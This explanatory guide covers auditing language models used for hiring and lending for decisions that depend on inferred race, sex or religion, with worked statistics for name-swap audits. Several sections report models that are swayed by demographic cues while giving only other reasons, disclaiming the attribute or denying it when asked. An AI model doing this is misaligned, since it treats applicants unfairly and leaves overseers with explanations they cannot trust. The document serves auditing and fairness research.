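# Detecting When a Language Model's Decisions Depend on Demographic Attributes It Inferred and Does Not Admit Using

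## What it means for a model to use an attribute and deny it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it is given. Employers and lenders can use such models to screen applications. The law restricts decisions based on protected attributes, which include race, sex, age, religion and disability. An application may not state these attributes, but it usually contains cues from which a person or a model can guess them, such as a first name, a college, a hobby or a turn of phrase. The guess, called an inferred attribute, can change the model's decision even when the model's written explanation gives only other reasons.

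In a constructed example, an employer uses a model to screen résumés. An auditor sends the model each of 1,000 résumés twice, once with a name from set A and once with a name from set B. The two sets suggest different ethnic groups, and nothing else on the résumé changes. The model recommends an interview for 57% of the résumés with A names and 54% of those with B names. At least 30 résumés therefore form discordant pairs, in which the two versions receive different decisions. The model also writes a short explanation of each decision, and all 2,000 explanations are about experience and skills.

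The numbers in the example are invented, but the gap is a realistic size. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) measured gaps of 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring decisions by models released in 2025. Whether the model in the example discriminates and lies about it involves several separate questions, even leaving aside whether chance could produce the gap and whether the law would call it disparate treatment or disparate impact.

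A demographic attribute can be involved in a model's decision and explanation in four ways. The text *reveals* the attribute if someone could guess it from cues such as a name. The model *represents* the attribute if its internal numbers differ systematically between the groups. The model *uses* the attribute, or is influenced by it, if changing the attribute alone changes the decision. The model *discloses* this use if it cites the attribute as a reason for the decision.

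### Activations, directions and chain of thought

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a second step transforms the result at each position. Each step adds its output to the list it received, so the state at any layer is the starting list plus everything added up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). These lists are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights, the numbers that fix how each layer computes, stay the same after training. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible next token, such as "Yes" or "No".

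These numbers have no labels, and a single one often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. One such pattern is a direction, which they usually find by subtracting one group's average activations from another's.

Real lists hold thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the averages at some layer are (4, 1) under A names and (1, 5) under B names, the difference is (3, −4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A new résumé's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. A résumé with activations (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2. The A average scores 1.6 and the B average −3.4, so this résumé lies on the A side.

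The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues find good support for it in some cases and clear counterexamples in others. They also warn that finding one direction for a concept does not rule out other representations of it elsewhere in the model.

Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model reads its earlier tokens as it produces the next ones, so this text can affect the decision. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and no mechanism copies the activations into it. Arcuschin and colleagues treat it as something to monitor, not as a true account of the computation.

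### How the four facts come apart

A input can reveal an attribute that the model does not represent. Suppose a résumé lists a tiny college that nearly everyone in the district associates with one faith. A local recruiter would make the connection, but a model whose training text hardly mentioned the college would lack the information to do so.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership in a well-known college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models they tested favored the candidates from the Black colleges. As they acknowledge, a college also signals prestige and region, so this preference is not necessarily an effect of race.

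A model can represent an attribute without using it to make a decision. A model that writes "her experience" in its explanation has to keep track of the applicant's sex to choose the pronoun, whether or not its decision depends on it. The supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes three internal values: *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. It then multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0, respectively, and adds the results. For the input (2, 3, 4), the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Anyone who inspects the network will find *i* + *j* perfectly encoded, but changing its value from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9 because the network multiplies it by zero.

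The same difference between containing information and using it appears in real models, though less cleanly. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, and *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argued that a probe's success is not evidence that the model uses the property. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They removed different components of the activations and counted how often the model's true-or-false answer flipped. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The study tested truth rather than demographics,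 but the same caution applies to finding ethnicity in a screening model's activations, which would not explain the three-point gap.

Outputs alone cannot always show whether a model failed to register a demographic cue or registered it without the decision depending on it. In one test by Arcuschin and colleagues, replacing European names with African ones moved a model's acceptance rate by only 0.4 points, and either possibility could explain that result.

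A model can use a demographic attribute without disclosing it. Karvonen and Marks show how Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, responded to the same résumé under two names. It recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams (She/her)" but not for "Todd Baker (He/him)". In both explanations, the model noted a long career in IT, an engineering degree and a military background, and criticized the résumé's formatting. It judged that the experience outweighed the formatting for Williams, but gave the formatting as one reason to reject Baker. Race and sex both changed between the versions, so this pair cannot show which of them mattered. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which the decision flipped with the demographic signal, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge demographics in any of them.

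That study found a preference for Black and female candidates, and Arcuschin and colleagues also found race and gender effects that favored minority and female applicants. None of the four facts depends on which group benefits.

### The forms a denial can take

The screening model in the running example leaves the attribute out of its reasons without explicitly denying that it used it. This silence is the form of denial that an auditor meets first. Each reason the model gives may be true. Arcuschin and colleagues show a loan application to which they added one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio was the same in both, but the model presented it as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as one that good credit outweighed in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved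 applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

A model may also mention an attribute and explicitly deny using it. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, often comments on applicants' demographics in its reasoning. In university admissions it cites them as an advantage, writing that one applicant, "likely underrepresented minority based on name", "adds diversity value". In loan decisions it writes that they are "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". This disclaimer proves that the model detected the applicant's demographics, but not that they had no effect on the decision, which may or may not be true.

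Disclaimers are hard to classify. Under the formal definition of Arcuschin and colleagues, a model that dismisses an attribute as "not a factor" has verbalized it. However, they also say that a mere mention should not count, and they concede that their automatic check flags Grok too readily. The stricter standard is more useful here because a false disclaimer would otherwise count as openness. Under that standard, an influence is unverbalized if the chain of thought does not cite the attribute as a reason. This would include any attribute that Grok calls irrelevant but that does shift its loan decisions.

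The remaining forms are self-reports, the model's answers to questions about its own decisions. An auditor can ask about one case ("Did the name affect this decision?") and get a "no", or ask about the model's conduct in general and get an assurance that it treats all applicants alike. The general assurance covers far more decisions, but it is poor evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would behave in certain ways, then compared the answers with measured behavior on nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. On DiscrimEval, which tests for demographic effects in decisions, it was −0.11.

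They also found that models understate harmful behavior when the question is about "you" instead of AI agents in general. This understatement did not appear on DiscrimEval, so it may not explain denials about demographics. The lack of correlation is still reason enough to give little weight to a model's answer of "I would not".

### Why a denial need not be a lie, and a confession need not be true

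To lie is to assert what one believes to be false. This requires some access to the truth, and there is good reason to doubt that a model has that access here. Influence is a comparison between two runs. When the model screens a résumé under a B name, it does not also screen the same résumé under an A name, so nothing in that run records what it would have decided. The model has even less basis for its general assurance. The gap between 57% and 54% exists only across 2,000 decisions, and as Blandfort and Pawar argue, no single pass through the network represents a rate of this kind.

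Even within one run, a model can use one process to make a decision and another to explain it. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* gives an example from arithmetic. When Claude explains how it added two numbers, it describes carrying digits, as taught in school, but its internal computation uses parallel paths of approximation. It learned the explanation from people's writing about sums and the computation from training on its task. People who write about hiring decisions mostly justify them by experience and skills, so a model that has learned from them could well give such reasons regardless of what caused its decision.

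A more direct test is to introduce a cause and ask the model about it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added directions for pain, sadness and fear to models' activations during a task. The additions changed between 79% and 100% of the task answers, depending on the setup, and the models did not report them. The most common exception was a Llama model that answered "a non-emotional push" after the fear direction was added. It gave this answer in 15 of 120 trials with the state present, and in 20 of 120 from the text alone.

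Concealment is still possible. Grok's remarks on applicants' names show that a model can state its guess, and another model might make the guess but leave it out because training discouraged such remarks. Arcuschin and colleagues leave open whether the omission is deliberate, because it defeats oversight either way. But a model could accurately write that an applicant is probably Hispanic and still have no way of telling whether that guess affected its decision.

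The same ignorance can produce false confessions. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, then had them state what their answers relied on. The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer but gave it at most once in four further tries without the suggestion. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of the influential cases and 65% of the others, so its confessions barely distinguished the two. Most models made the opposite error of failing to credit suggestions that had influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest in the study, credited an influential suggestion only 10% of the time.

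A suggested answer is a far more visible influence than a name on a résumé, so we shouldn't expect models to acknowledge the influence of names more often. If the screening model cited the name as a reason in all 2,000 explanations, it would be right about the discordant pairs but wrong about every résumé that got the same decision under both names.

An auditor therefore needs to check a model's claim that it did or did not use an attribute against other evidence. Anyone who can send a model text can compare its outputs, but reading or changing its activations requires access to the weights. Karvonen and Marks, for instance, tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini through their outputs and altered activations only in Gemma and Mistral models, whose weights are public.

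| Method | Fact it tests | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the attribute from an anonymised text | Revealed | Outputs |
| Name-swap audit: identical cases that differ only in a name or other cue | Used (influence of the cue) | Outputs |
| Controls on the audit, such as other names or other cues | Used (whether the attribute, and not something else about the cue, has the influence) | Outputs |
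| Comparing decisions with the stated reasons | Disclosed | Outputs and reasoning text |
| Asking the model whether the attribute mattered | Disclosed | Outputs |
| Training a probe on the activations | Represented | Weights |
| Causal mediation: measuring how much of the effect passes through the representation | Used, by way of the representation | Weights |
| Removing or shifting a direction in the activations | Used, by way of the representation | Weights |

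## Testing whether the model can guess the attribute from an anonymised text

Some employers remove names, gender and nationality from applications before screening them, assuming this hides the applicant's background. If a model could not infer the applicant's ethnicity from the remaining text, ethnicity could not have affected its decision, and an investigation could end there. An auditor can easily test the assumption by giving the model an anonymized résumé and asking it to guess the applicant's ethnicity.

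Language models have been good at guessing personal attributes from text for some years. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, sex and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne because a comment mentioned a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver used mostly in that city. The researchers had labeled the profiles by reading them, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers. Anonymization tools did not prevent these inferences, because the tools left slang and local references in place.

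### Running the test

The auditor first deletes explicit identifiers: names, pronouns, titles, email addresses, profile links and words such as "waitress". The model then receives one résumé at a time, without the job description, and chooses a group from a list that also offers "cannot determine".

The wording of this question affects the result. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* that a model given no text often chooses between "male" and "female" based on the order of the options, so an auditor should ask in both orders. The question must also specify which person it is about. In court judgments that involved several people, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, identified the sex of the first-named person almost perfectly but tended to assign the same sex to everyone else. A recommendation letter, which describes one person and is written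 by another, could cause the same error.

Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 anonymized résumés, half from each of two groups. The model guesses the group for 600 of them, gets 450 right, and abstains on the other 400. Random guessing on 600 résumés would get about 300 right, with a standard deviation of about 12, so luck cannot explain the result. The model is right in 75% of its guesses but identifies the group for only 45% of all the résumés. Replacing each abstention with a coin toss would raise the total to about 650, or 65%, which is the figure to compare with the 50% expected from chance.

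When most of the texts are about one group, always guessing that group is right more than half the time. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, trained classifiers on 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical residency program, after changing the male words to female ones. The best classifier identified the applicant's gender correctly for 68% of letters. But 69% of the letters were for men, so a program that always answered "male" would do about as well.

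This trick gives a low macro-F1. For a given group, precision is the share of guesses naming the group that are right, and recall is the share of the group's members that are correctly identified. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across groups. Always answering "male" gives an F1 of 0.82 for men (precision 0.69, recall 1) and 0 for women, so the macro-F1 is 0.41.

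The auditor should also compare the model with a program that only counts words. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seeker profiles, each under 40 different names, producing 1,200 résumés per model. They then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles. The program scored each word in a résumé by multiplying its count there by 1 + log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of résumés and *n* is the number containing the word. A word that occurs twice in a résumé scores 2 × (1 + log 4), or about 4.8, if 300 of the 1,200 résumés contain it, and 2 if all of them do. A logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, then predicted the gender of the original name. All résumés from the same profile were used either for training or for testing,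 never both.

This program reached an AUC of 0.90 for gender on the résumés GPT-4o mini wrote. AUC is the probability that the program rates a random man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a random woman's, and 0.5 is chance. The program relied mostly on the choice of synonyms. GPT-4o mini used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for "specialist", more often under female names, and the gendered forms *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* more often under male ones. An applicant who gives a chatbot their name and asks for a résumé may therefore get one that reveals their gender even after someone has neutralized every gendered word. The AUC for distinguishing résumés written under German names from those written under Turkish names was 0.50.

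If the word counter succeeds where the model fails, the text does reveal the attribute. If the model does better, it is drawing on more than word frequencies. Zaman and Garimella (2026) found that a model did better in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after deleting messages that stated the users' demographics. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, inferred gender with an F1 of 0.76 (weighted by group size), against 0.64 for a conventional classifier and 0.52 for always naming the larger group.

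### Which cues reveal which attribute

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied anonymized résumés in Singapore. They generated 100 résumés, each for a different job advertisement, and added four lines to each, covering languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The lines suggested that the candidate was a man or a woman and was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. A Malay man might speak Malay and practice silat, a martial art, and an Indian woman might speak Tamil and perform Bharatanatyam, a classical dance. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, or 4,000 in total, which differed from the originals only in these lines.

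The models that took the guessing test reached a macro-F1 of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. To find out which cues mattered, the researchers removed one kind of line after another and repeated the test. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, gave these results:

| Lines left on the résumé | Ethnicity (macro-F1) | Gender (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
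| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and gender from activities, volunteering and hobbies together. Their scores are probably near the upper limit of what they can do, because the prompt asked for a "best guess based on stereotypes" and allowed "Unsure" only if a résumé contained no cues. Thirty-two volunteers who saw all four lines also found the cues easy, reaching an F1 of 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity.

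Tan and colleagues then had 18 models screen the résumés. In one setting, a model chose between a résumé with the added lines and the same résumé without them. In the other, it scored each résumé out of 100. Chinese men did best in both, with an average rank among the eight groups of 1.3 in the comparisons and 2.3 in the scoring. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons and Malay women in the scoring, with average ranks of about 6.6. The gaps between groups were modest, with the best and worst groups' win rates in the comparisons differing by about 7 percentage points for the average model.

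These results are consistent with the models using ethnicity, but the added lines could matter for other reasons. A robotics club, for instance, may suggest technical ability. The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons with four models on résumés that differed only in the languages line. The Chinese-associated version won most often with all four, and its lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini. Hobbies cannot explain that lead, but a model might still value Mandarin in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, even though none of the advertisements required it.

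### Why obvious cues make all models look alike

Tan and colleagues always removed the languages last, so they did not test whether the other lines would reveal ethnicity without the languages. Chen and Xiao (2026) point out this gap in *Beyond the Name* and run the missing test. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and listed only English under languages in every version. They then varied the text about community work, activities and interests to suggest one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The cues came in three tiers (explicit, community ties and subtle). Each résumé had two texts for each combination of background and tier, plus one version without cues, which made 31 variants per résumé, for a total of 620.

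Nine models with public weights guessed each candidate's background, with the option to answer "cannot determine". Their overall recovery rate, the share of résumés for which they named the intended group, was 0.757, so deleting the languages line does not make a résumé anonymous. Every model had a recovery rate of 1.000 in the strongest tier, while the rates ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 in the faintest.

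If a cue is plain enough for the weakest model, the test can't distinguish that model from a stronger one. The cues in Singapore included Tamil and volunteering at a mosque, and the scores there also bunched near 1. A carefully anonymized résumé contains mostly faint cues, and on those the best of the nine models recovered the applicant's background eight times as often as the worst. An employer who saw only the results for plain cues could wrongly conclude that all models are equally able to infer an applicant's background.

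A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one. The model with a rate of 0.086 did worse than random guessing among the five groups, which would be right 20% of the time. A model can score below chance by abstaining or by repeatedly choosing the wrong group, so an auditor should count abstentions and wrong guesses separately. Chen and Xiao report that even with subtle cues, the models chose particular groups instead of abstaining.

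Wrong guesses matter because a model could act on them too. In the ChatGPT histories, Llama identified only half of the women as women, and Zaman and Garimella found that its explanations often treated technical topics as a sign of a male user. A screening model that made the same association might treat a female engineer as a man. Scoring the guesses against applicants' real attributes would count this only as a failure to identify her gender.

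### Guessing without any cues

Models may also guess an attribute when the text contains no evidence of it. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions with no demographic information, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked them to infer the asker's gender, race, income level, location and education. Abstaining was the only justified response, but GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 picked an answer for nearly every question. GPT-5 almost always abstained. Most models that guessed chose "male" more often than "female", and they overwhelmingly chose "white", "urban" and "high" education.

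GPT-4.1 mini attributed 157 of the questions to men and 53 to women. If it guessed in the same proportions on résumés without cues, it would correctly classify about 75% of the men and 25% of the women, an average of 50%, the same as chance. An auditor who looked only at the men would think the model could recognize them. The test should therefore include texts without cues, to show which group the model guesses by default.

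The original prompt listed two values for each attribute and did not offer "unknown". When Panda and colleagues told the same models to avoid stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" unless there were clear clues, the guesses about gender and race almost disappeared on the same questions. How often a model guesses therefore depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 differed from the other models under the original prompt, which suggests that training also matters.

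### Guessing on request and guessing during a decision

Asking the model to guess an attribute can direct it to cues that it might ignore when judging an applicant's experience. A correct guess therefore does not show that the model infers the attribute when it screens applicants, let alone that it uses the inference.

The nine models in *Beyond the Name* also scored the résumés for suitability. Chen and Xiao estimate that any effect shared by the minority backgrounds, relative to the Anglo one, was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate. The researchers caution that a small effect might not show up in such coarse outcomes, but the models' success at guessing clearly did not lead to a large one.

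Panda and colleagues tried to show that the guesses affect ordinary answers. They compared three models' plain answers to the questions with answers written for a man and for a woman. The plain answers were slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. Where GPT-4.1 mini had guessed "male", for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the male version and 0.96 to the female one. The topic of the question could produce the same pattern. A question about caring for a relative might lead a model to guess "female" when asked, and also to write an answer that resembles its answers for women, without guessing the user's gender as it writes. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would have to change the cue and see whether the answer changes, or examine the activations while the model writes the answer.

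### Refusals and wrong guesses

A model may refuse to guess an attribute even when the text reveals it. GPT-5 was right to abstain on questions without cues, but a model trained not to comment on people's ethnicity might also abstain on a résumé that made it obvious. An auditor can reword the prompt, try another model or train a classifier. If any of these recovers the attribute, the text reveals it, although the screening model may still be unable to infer it. The scoring of refusals also matters. When Duong and colleagues tested a model that declined some questions, whether one method of anonymizing medical texts appeared more private than another depended on how they counted the refusals.

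Wrong guesses can be equally misleading. In another test, Duong and colleagues replaced words that indicated a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" with "she" and "wife" with "husband". GPT-4o mini then gave the patient's true sex an average probability of only 0.25. The usual measures reward an edit when the model guesses wrong, so this version of the text scored as the most private. But when the researchers told the model about the swap, the average rose to 0.77 on the same texts. The earlier AUC of 0.18 was already a sign of the problem, because a value so far below 0.5 means that the model separates the sexes well but attaches the wrong labels. A screening model that mislabels two groups in this way could still treat them differently, and just as consistently as if it had labelled them correctly.

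One classifier's failure to beat chance proves little about how others would perform. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, removed names, gendered words and hobbies from real résumés submitted to US technology firms. A word-counting program still reached an AUC of 0.75 for gender, and a neural network that reads words in context reached 0.82. Removing the 1,000 words that most helped the network lowered its AUC only to 0.78. They had to remove 40,000 to lower it to 0.54, and they did not retrain the network on the remaining words, so a new one might have found other cues. Well before that point, the edited résumés had become less useful for predicting which applicants the firms would call back. An employer is therefore unlikely to be able to guarantee that a résumé hides the applicant's gender while keeping it informative enough for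 screening.

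## Running a name-swap audit

An auditor can test whether a cue influences a model's decisions by changing the cue and keeping everything else the same. The method comes from research on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names to fictitious résumés and sent them to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. They got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with African American-sounding names, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*.

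If a model retains nothing from earlier requests, an auditor can send it the same résumé under two names and compare the decisions directly. Researchers who study employers have to vary the résumés as well, because an employer would notice the same one arriving twice under different names.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used the method on a language model in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had Claude 2.0 make 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a loan. They stated the person's age, race and gender in every combination, which made 9,450 prompts. A yes was more likely for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely for people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the race.

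In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The eight models they tested rated women moderately higher than men, and mostly rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than white ones.

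### Fixing the prompt and collecting cases

The auditor first chooses the decision to test and the prompt, preferably copying the ones the employer uses. Details that seem unrelated to demographics can matter. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic context about the employer produced a bias that did not appear with a bare prompt. Whether the model reasons before it answers can also matter. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer with the single word "yes" or "no", and they turned off reasoning in models that normally reason first. Their results may not carry over to an employer who leaves reasoning on.

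The audit also needs cases where a different name could change the decision. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked eight models to assess mortgage applications. The smaller Llama 3 model approved every application, so its approvals could not differ by race, although it did suggest higher interest rates for Black applicants. If nearly every case gets the same answer in a short trial run, the test needs harder cases or a stricter prompt.

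The cases should resemble those the model will handle, including borderline ones, where a small influence is most likely to change the outcome. They should not contain details that contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues removed mentions of a husband or wife and replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities of similar rank, chosen without regard to race or gender.

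A case can also contain a detail that settles the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to judge how much pain a patient was in. The first version of their cases included the patient's own rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. No bias could have shown up in those answers, so they removed the rating.

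### Choosing names and building the versions

Auditors may misjudge which group a name suggests, so they need to validate the names they use. Bowen and colleagues took names from a published set and kept only those that more than 80% of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as white. Gaebler and colleagues used North Carolina voter records to train a classifier that predicts race and gender from a full name, then kept the 20 names that most strongly indicated each group.

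These checks show what a name suggests to people or in public records, but the model might not make the same association. So Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.

Each group needs several names, because a model may respond to one particular name. Young and Matthews used two names for white men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of the seven other groups 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who used only Greg Baker for white men would have attributed the effect of one name to race and sex.

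The auditor then writes one prompt for each combination of case and group, so 1,000 résumés make 2,000 prompts with two groups and 8,000 with eight. Assigning names at random within each group prevents any one name from always appearing on the strongest résumés.

The versions should differ only in the cue. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changed several things at once, pairing female names with wording such as "people manager" and male names with wording such as "technical lead". The five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. On 300 résumés, the researchers then varied the name line, which included the title and pronouns, separately from the wording. Where they could detect an effect of the name line, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from wording that an employer might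 consider relevant to the job.

### Choosing the response format

A yes-or-no answer is closest to the decision an employer makes, but it misses any shift too small to change the answer. If the model's provider reveals the probability of each possible next token, the auditor can compare the probability of "yes" under the two names.

Tamkin and colleagues converted these probabilities to log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "yes". Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. Log odds therefore let an auditor compare borderline cases with cases where the model was nearly certain to say yes.

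A score can also reveal small shifts. Bowen and colleagues found that all eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the models whose approvals showed no clear gap. But a difference in scores harms an applicant only if it changes a decision. If an employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, an applicant whose score drops from 90 to 88 still gets an interview.

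The third option is to have the model rank applicants or choose between two of them. The model then can't approve everyone, and even a slight preference can decide between similar candidates. The format can change the size of the measured gap, so the auditor should choose it before seeing results.

### Setting the test in advance and running it

An auditor who looks for the largest gap across several names, formats and subgroups will nearly always find one to report. Writing down the main comparison, the statistical test and the number of cases before starting guards against this. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness protocol of this kind, restricts its main tests to results pooled across subject areas. It gives only a descriptive estimate for each area, and its software labels any group of fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

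The auditor sends each version as a separate request and saves the full response. The auditor also counts failures to answer by group, because leaving them out can hide a difference in treatment. In the mortgage audit, Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant.

Sending some prompts twice unchanged is also worthwhile, because models do not always give the same answer. When Young and Matthews repeated a prompt exactly, with a new random seed, Mistral's Ministral 3 14B changed its answer on whether to recommend a strong opioid in 16% of pairs. When they also changed the patient's name to one from another group, it did so in 19%. Most of the discordant pairs in such an audit would have occurred without a name change. But random changes should favor each group about equally often, so the auditor can check which group the discordant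 pairs favor instead of only counting them.

### Analyzing the 1,000 résumés

In the running example, the interview rates of 57% for A names and 54% for B names come from these results:

| | B name: interview | B name: no interview |
|---|---|---|
| **A name: interview** | 510 | 60 |
| **A name: no interview** | 30 | 400 |

The name made no difference for 910 of the 1,000 résumés. Of the 90 discordant pairs, 60 favored the A name and 30 favored the B name. The gap is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

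McNemar's test asks whether chance could plausibly produce such an uneven split. If neither group had an advantage, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. Ninety tosses give 45 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √90/2, or about 4.74. Sixty is 15 above the average, which is 3.16 standard deviations. The test uses the square of this number, which can be calculated directly from the two counts, *b* and *c*:

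(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)²/90 = 10

A value of 10 or more would occur by chance about 16 times in 10,000, so the *p*-value is 0.0016. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

To estimate the size of the gap, the auditor scores each pair as +1 if only the A name gets an interview, −1 if only the B name does, and 0 otherwise. The mean of the 1,000 scores is 0.03, a gap of 3 percentage points, and their standard deviation is about 0.30. Dividing 0.30 by √1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.0094. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.15 to 4.85 percentage points.

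Without the pairing, the result would be very different. Treating the data as 1,000 A applicants and 1,000 unrelated B applicants gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, because differences in quality between résumés then count as noise. Pairing removes that noise by comparing each résumé with itself under the two names.

Gao and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test that subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring it, which makes the test more cautious. In the running example, this lowers the statistic to 9.3 and raises *p* to 0.0022. With few discordant pairs, an auditor can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, but this exact test tends to miss real effects. The mid-*p* version reduces this problem by subtracting the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. For a split of 9 to 2, the exact *p*-value is 0.065 and the mid-*p* value is 0.039.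 Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that both the mid-*p* and the ordinary version were better than the exact test.

### How many cases the audit needs

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Auditors often aim for 80%. Young and Matthews calculate the smallest difference that a test can detect with this power as 2.80 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *n* is the number of pairs. The value 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power.

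In the running example *s* is 0.30. To detect a gap of 0.03, √*n* must be 2.80 × 0.30/0.03, or 28, so the auditor needs about 780 pairs. With 1,000 pairs the power is about 89%.

The value of *s* depends on how many pairs are discordant, and the auditor has to estimate it before the audit, usually from a trial run. In the audits by Arcuschin and colleagues, between 5% and 20% of pairs were discordant. If the model in the running example changed its decision in 20% of pairs instead of 9%, detecting the same gap would take more than 1,700 pairs.

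An audit's ability to detect bias depends mostly on the number of discordant pairs and how unevenly they split. A split of 2 to 1, as in the running example, takes about 70 discordant pairs to detect with 80% power. *Qistas* gives about 30 for a split of 3 to 1. A test with 50 pairs would reach 30 discordant pairs only if 60% of them were discordant, so a small audit can detect little except blatant bias.

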